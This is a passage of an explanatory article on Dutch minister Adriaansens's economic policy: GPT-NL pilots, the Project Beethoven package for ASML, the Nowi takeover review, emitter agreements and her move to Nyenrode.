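Pilots are a better test because several compare GPT-NL with the models that public bodies already use. The first five began in February 2026. They include a chatbot used by nearly 30 municipalities, a tool that helps civil servants write clearer letters, and evidence sorting at the NFI. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) pointed out that none of these first users came from the open market, since the interior ministry paid for three pilots, and TNO and the NFI, which are building the model, ran the other two.

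The team had hoped for ten users by spring. In June the KB, the national library, announced its own study and named only three other partners: the interior ministry, TNO and the NFI. The newspaper publisher DPG Media has since joined as a commercial user and was testing the model in its newsroom in November.

GPT-NL had still not been generally released by then. In June, the KB had said it expected a public version at the end of the year. The freely licensed part of the training data is already online, but the model itself is less open than the cabinet's term "open language model" suggests. Users have to request the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and accept a controlled licence. TNO's *GPT-NL*, the project's web page, explains that this lets the team know who is using the model and tell them if, for example, a supplier withdraws its data.

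The interior ministry now leads the project, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026). The team is considering a stronger, multilingual successor, but Computer Weekly judged that the original €13.5 million could not cover the continued investment needed to scale up. Lensink said many people had realised only later that the work would not end with the first version.

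## Industrial policy, the caretaker year and her departure

Adriaansens wanted above all to keep the Netherlands attractive to business. According to DutchNews' *Ministers focus on business climate amid skills shortage fears* (2024), she told the radio station BNR in March 2024 that the government had to work on this every day. Hardly anyone in her party would have disagreed with that aim, so her decisions are a better guide to what she meant by it. She had to respond when the country's most valuable company threatened to grow abroad, when a Chinese-owned firm bought a Dutch start-up, and when heavy industry needed help to cut its emissions.

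### Project Beethoven

ASML, based in Veldhoven near Eindhoven, makes the machines that print circuits onto computer chips and is the only maker of the most advanced type. In January 2024 its chief executive, Peter Wennink, told a Dutch newspaper that the company could expand in the Netherlands but also elsewhere. By March he was complaining openly about political instability and plans to reduce the "30% ruling", a tax break for skilled workers from abroad. ASML also thought the state had neglected the roads, housing and power grid around Eindhoven.

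Other companies had similar complaints. More than a dozen large Dutch firms were considering moving operations abroad, according to a survey described in Reuters' *Dutch will spend $2.7 billion on improving infrastructure to keep ASML* (2024). According to the Tweede Kamer's record of question time, an MP called ASML's warning an alarm bell and asked Adriaansens how she interpreted it.

On 28 March 2024 she and four colleagues presented a package called Project Beethoven. In their letter, printed in the Eerste Kamer's *Innovatiebeleid* (2024), they put the total at €2.51 billion up to 2030, of which the state would pay €1.73 billion and the region and companies €778 million. From 2031 the state would add about €80 million a year for education. According to DutchNews' *€2.5 billion earmarked for Eindhoven talent, housing, mobility* (2024), Adriaansens said "ASML is our Messi", describing the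 company as a star player who gets everyone on board.

The ministers gave the amounts for each purpose in different parts of the letter. Put together, in millions of euros, they look like this:

| Purpose | State | Region and companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training technical staff | 450 | 225 | 675 |
| Roads, buses and Eindhoven's station | 718 | 340 | 1,058 |
| Housing | 212.5 | 212.5 | 425 |
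| Technology in primary and secondary schools | 352 | – | 352 |
| Total | 1,732.5 | 777.5 | 2,510 |

The last purpose is a programme called Techkwadraat. The ministers did not explicitly say they had counted it, but the published totals add up only if it is included. The cabinet had awarded Techkwadraat €352 million earlier that month, €206 million of it conditionally. Without that grant, the state's share was about €1.38 billion, a fifth less than the headline figure.

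ASML itself received none of this as a subsidy. The chip sector needed 72,000 more workers by 2030, and the package was supposed to train them, house them and get them to work. It included nearly 20,000 homes on top of the 45,000 already planned, and the technical colleges and universities of Delft, Groningen and Enschede were to share in the training money. In *Project Beethoven*, Houtzager (2024) called this an unprecedented industrial policy. That seems too strong, because the Dutch state spent billions of guilders in the 1970s and early 1980s on the shipbuilder RSV, which went bankrupt anyway. The region would have kept Beethoven's houses and roads even if ASML had later left.

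In return, the cabinet expected ASML to keep investing and keep its headquarters in the Netherlands, including for tax purposes, but no contract required this. The government did have some leverage because it had based the package on the industry's current investment plans and would adjust its commitment if they changed, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to invest euro 2.5 billion to strengthen business climate* (2024). ASML welcomed the plans but replied that it had only ever been deciding where to grow, not whether to stay, and had not yet made that decision.

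Some critics wanted more. Eindhoven's mayor, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, had recently asked for €5 billion to €8 billion, according to Innovation Origins. A commentator in the trade magazine Bits&Chips (2024) called the package a great step forward but doubted that a one-time investment could make up for earlier mistakes. In a letter of May 2025, published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the next cabinet wrote that Beethoven dealt with the conditions for growth and did not invest in the industry's capacity to innovate and compete.

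Zeedijk (2024), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, asked Adriaansens on behalf of Nieuw Sociaal Contract whether the state and the region had signed their covenant on 28 March, and what the House could still decide. Zeedijk also asked how far the Brainport foundation, which represented the region, could hold its members to the agreement. These were good questions, because 21 municipalities and a province had to find their share of the money.

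People already living around Eindhoven also had reason to worry. In a debate in October 2025, Van Meetelen of the PVV said that growth had to stay in balance with life in the region, where doctors' practices and schools were too full and sports clubs had long waiting lists (Eerste Kamer, 2025). Adriaansens and her colleagues had promised only to study such services.

The next cabinet kept the plan. In July 2024 it assigned the Eindhoven region €275 million of the €450 million for training, according to *Eindhoven receives 275 million euros for chip eduction* in Cursor, the local technical university's newspaper.

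Building was harder because Dutch courts had tightened the rules on nitrogen emissions near nature reserves and a full power grid made new connections difficult. The region needed 116 new medium-voltage stations within six years and was on course to build only half the homes it wanted, according to Techzine's *Dutch attempt to keep ASML is at a gridlock*. Beethoven offered little on either problem. Its commitments on the grid were a study and a coordinator for the most urgent cases.

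ASML nevertheless chose Eindhoven. In April 2024, weeks after the package, it signed a letter of intent with the city for a site near the airport with room for about 20,000 workers. Roos (2026) reported in *ASML's BIC expansion gets the final green light* that in March 2026 the city approved the zoning and the province granted an exceptional nitrogen permit, citing the worldwide strategic importance of ASML's machines. Construction began on 8 September 2026. ASML (2026) expects the first phase to be ready in 2029 and to hold at least 3,000 people, mostly staff moving from its other sites. In March the company had still hoped to have 5,000 people there by early 2028.

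Sterling's *ASML breaks ground on new manufacturing facilities in major expansion* called the new campus a vote of confidence in the Dutch national and local governments. This is the best evidence that Beethoven worked, but it is hard to say how much credit the package deserves. ASML needed more space somewhere, because growing demand for AI chips had led customers to book nearly all of its capacity for its most advanced machines through 2027. It also had thousands of employees and suppliers around Veldhoven that it could not easily move. The package probably made the choice easier, and the permits from the city and the province were at least as important.

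The minister for foreign trade, Liesje Schreinemacher, rather than Adriaansens, was responsible for controls on ASML's exports to China. In 2023 Schreinemacher announced licence requirements for some of the company's older but still advanced machines. On export controls, the Beethoven letter promised only more European coordination and regular talks with the industry. Adriaansens's own ministry was responsible for screening foreign takeovers.

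### Nowi and Nexperia

In November 2022 the chipmaker Nexperia bought Nowi, a Delft start-up with about 40 employees. Nowi designs chips that collect small amounts of energy from light or vibrations, so simple devices can run without a battery. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, but the Chinese company Wingtech owns it. Investment funds with links to Chinese regional authorities owned a little under 20% of Wingtech, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch government scrutinizes Nowi takeover by Nexperia*.

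The Netherlands had no general law for screening such deals until 1 June 2023, when the Vifo Act took effect. It lets the ministry's Investment Screening Bureau review certain purchases made since September 2020. The ministry had announced in January that it would investigate Nowi, and Adriaansens confirmed this when the law came in. She said that sensitive technologies such as chips, sensors and quantum technology carried a risk of military use. That same month the British government was defending its decision to make Nexperia give up a chip factory in Wales.

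Not everyone saw the danger. Bits&Chips' *Are Nowi's chips as strategic as yogurt?* described how France had once been ridiculed for treating yogurt as a strategic product.

On 27 November 2023 Adriaansens told parliament that there were "no legal objections" to the purchase, Van Campenhout and Van Overstraeten reported for Reuters. The bureau could retroactively review only companies that made military or dual-use goods (civilian products with a possible military use), and it concluded that Nowi made neither. Nexperia therefore did not have to notify the deal, according to Houthoff's *Dutch government allows Nexperias takeover of Nowi* (2023). Houthoff was Nexperia's law firm, but van Gerven's *“No legal objections” to Nexperia’s acquisition of Nowi, says minister* gives the same explanation.

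The ministry based its decision on what Nowi made, without reaching the question of who owned the buyer. Bloomberg Law's *Netherlands Backs Chinese-Owned Nexperia’s Takeover of Nowi* (2023) therefore read too much into the decision in treating it as a signal that the country was still open to business with China. Computable reported that the ministry considered Wingtech's ties to the Chinese state irrelevant, and contrasted this with the British view. The ministry was probably right under the law as it stood, but Adriaansens had raised expectations by talking about military risks before the bureau had checked whether the law applied.

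In the autumn of 2025, Vincent Karremans, by then the VVD minister of economic affairs, took partial control of Nexperia's decisions under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for securing essential goods in an emergency. No Dutch government had used this power before, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*. The cabinet cited security and supply risks. A chip shortage followed, and Germany's competition authority let carmakers share information to manage it, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025). Karremans suspended his order in November.

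Karremans's use of emergency powers over Nexperia is weak evidence that Adriaansens should have stopped the Nowi deal. He was worried about how Nexperia ran its business and whether Europe would keep getting its ordinary chips, which had little to do with Nowi, a small designer of energy-saving parts. He also didn't use the takeover law. The affair is, however, a reason to think the 2023 review was too narrow, because Dutch officials had spent months looking at a purchase by Nexperia without having to decide whether Nexperia's owner was a risk.

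### Agreements with the largest polluters

The coalition of 2022 had also promised "tailored agreements" with the 10 to 20 largest industrial emitters. Each company would cut its emissions faster or further than the law required, and the state would help with subsidies, permits and connections to new energy networks. Adriaansens led much of this work. The companies included Tata Steel in IJmuiden, the chemical company Dow in Terneuzen and the fertiliser maker Yara in Sluiskil.

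This was the hardest version of her general problem, because a factory can also lower Dutch emissions by closing while production moves to another country. Opponents objected that the state would pay profitable polluters for cuts that European carbon prices would force them to make anyway. That objection is stronger for companies that would invest without help than for those that would leave.

Talks went from a statement of principles to a letter of intent and then to a contract. Adriaansens got companies to sign the early documents, but the first binding agreement, with the salt and chlorine producer Nobian, came after she left office. Tata Steel and the government reached a letter of intent only in September 2025, with up to €2 billion in public money. Some delay was unavoidable, because the companies' plants depended on power lines and pipelines that did not exist yet. Still, two and a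 half years without a contract is a poor result for a policy that was supposed to speed things up.

### The caretaker year

The cabinet fell on 7 July 2023, when the four coalition parties could not agree on limits to family reunification for refugees. Prime Minister Rutte offered the king the resignation of all the ministers, and the cabinet stayed on as a caretaker until its successor took office, as is usual in the Netherlands. The PVV won the election in November, and the parties then needed more than seven months to form a government, so Adriaansens was a caretaker for about 40% of her term.

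No law lists what a caretaker minister may do. By convention, either house of parliament can declare a subject "controversial", and the cabinet then leaves it for the next cabinet. Ministers keep running their departments, applying existing laws, negotiating in Brussels and dealing with anything urgent. They can also start something new if parliament wants it.

The caretaker cabinet promised €1.73 billion for Eindhoven, subject to parliament's approval. The ministers justified this by pointing to motions from the CDA, Nieuw Sociaal Contract and the Christian party SGP asking for action. Waiting would also have been risky, since ASML was choosing a site and nobody knew when there would be a new government.

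Adriaansens had been more hesitant about the National Growth Fund, which paid for much of Dutch AI research. She had planned a new round of applications for 2024. She wrote to the Tweede Kamer that she would publish the rules only after it had had a chance to discuss them with her, because publication would raise applicants' expectations. This was sensible because the fund's future was in doubt.

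In March 2024 the government put the fund on hold, according to Computable. On 19 March the House rejected two motions by Joost Sneller of D66 that asked for quick clarity about the new round and for no cuts to the fund. Adriaansens's letter about the votes, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Nationaal Groeifonds voor het jaar 2024* (2024), is dated 28 March, the same day as the Beethoven letter. Beethoven took €1.28 billion from the fund. The ministers argued that this suited the fund's purpose of raising future earnings, and the chip industry may well raise them. But other applicants were still waiting to compete for the money, and the next coalition cancelled the remaining rounds.

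She left tax policy mostly unsettled. Parliament had voted for several of the measures that companies disliked, and the Beethoven letter only promised another letter about alternatives. Complaints about the business climate continued after she left. In July 2025 Karremans, by then a caretaker minister himself, wrote in a letter that more and more companies were choosing to settle elsewhere (Tweede Kamer, *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaten van het Ministerie van Economische Zaken*, 2025). He added that the economy was never a caretaker, even when the cabinet was. His intervention at Nexperia about three months later showed that a caretaker minister could still act on a matter he considered urgent.

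### Handover and Nyenrode

Adriaansens left office on 2 July 2024, when the cabinet of Dick Schoof took over. The new coalition split her ministry in two, with Dirk Beljaarts of the PVV as Minister of Economic Affairs and Sophie Hermans of the VVD as Minister of Climate Policy and Green Growth. Hermans mostly took over Rob Jetten's work as climate and energy minister, so most of Adriaansens's own work, including Beethoven, went to Beljaarts, but the tailored agreements went to Hermans. Jetten became prime minister on 23 February 2026, and his cabinet merged the two ministries again.

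The VVD was part of Schoof's coalition, but Adriaansens did not get a post in it. It is hard to know whether she wanted one, since parties discuss such jobs in private. The career summary that Nyenrode Business University published in January 2025 lists no political office after her time as minister.

On 1 February 2025 she became chair of Nyenrode, a private university in Breukelen that companies founded in 1946. Its previous chair, Koen Becking, had stepped down four months earlier. Adriaansens said she wanted to strengthen the university's ties with business. The job suited her because she had run a consultancy and knew many of the country's executives. She still held it in late 2026. Nyenrode Business University's *University Board* lists her as chair, and the university's news up to 26 November announced no successor.

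Her speeches there have mostly continued the themes of her time in government. In September 2025 she called for a stronger European market and more innovation, and argued that protectionism never works out well, according to Nyenrode Business University's *Changing geopolitical dynamics take center stage during academic year opening* (2025). She credited entrepreneurs with technologies that "pull us out of chaos". Her own ministry had also relied on public money, with over a billion euros for one industry. This does not contradict her view of protectionism, because spending on schools and roads is not a trade barrier.

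A year later she was more worried about dependence. She said that open trade had brought peace and prosperity since the Second World War but had also made countries dependent on each other in risky ways, including for energy. She wanted the Netherlands to be "not less connected to the world, but less vulnerable", as Nyenrode Business University's *Nyenrode opens academic year with ‘the art of making things possible’* (2026) reported.

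Discussing AI in the same speech, she saw tremendous opportunities in new technology but also mentioned social media addiction, autonomous weapons and digital security. She said leaders had to ask what was socially desirable as well as what was possible. In her view, such limits do not slow innovation, because responsible innovation depends on them. As minister she had usually started with the opportunities and worried that Europe was falling behind. Her emphasis had noticeably changed, although it is easy to call for limits at a university ceremony, and she did not name any that companies would find inconvenient.
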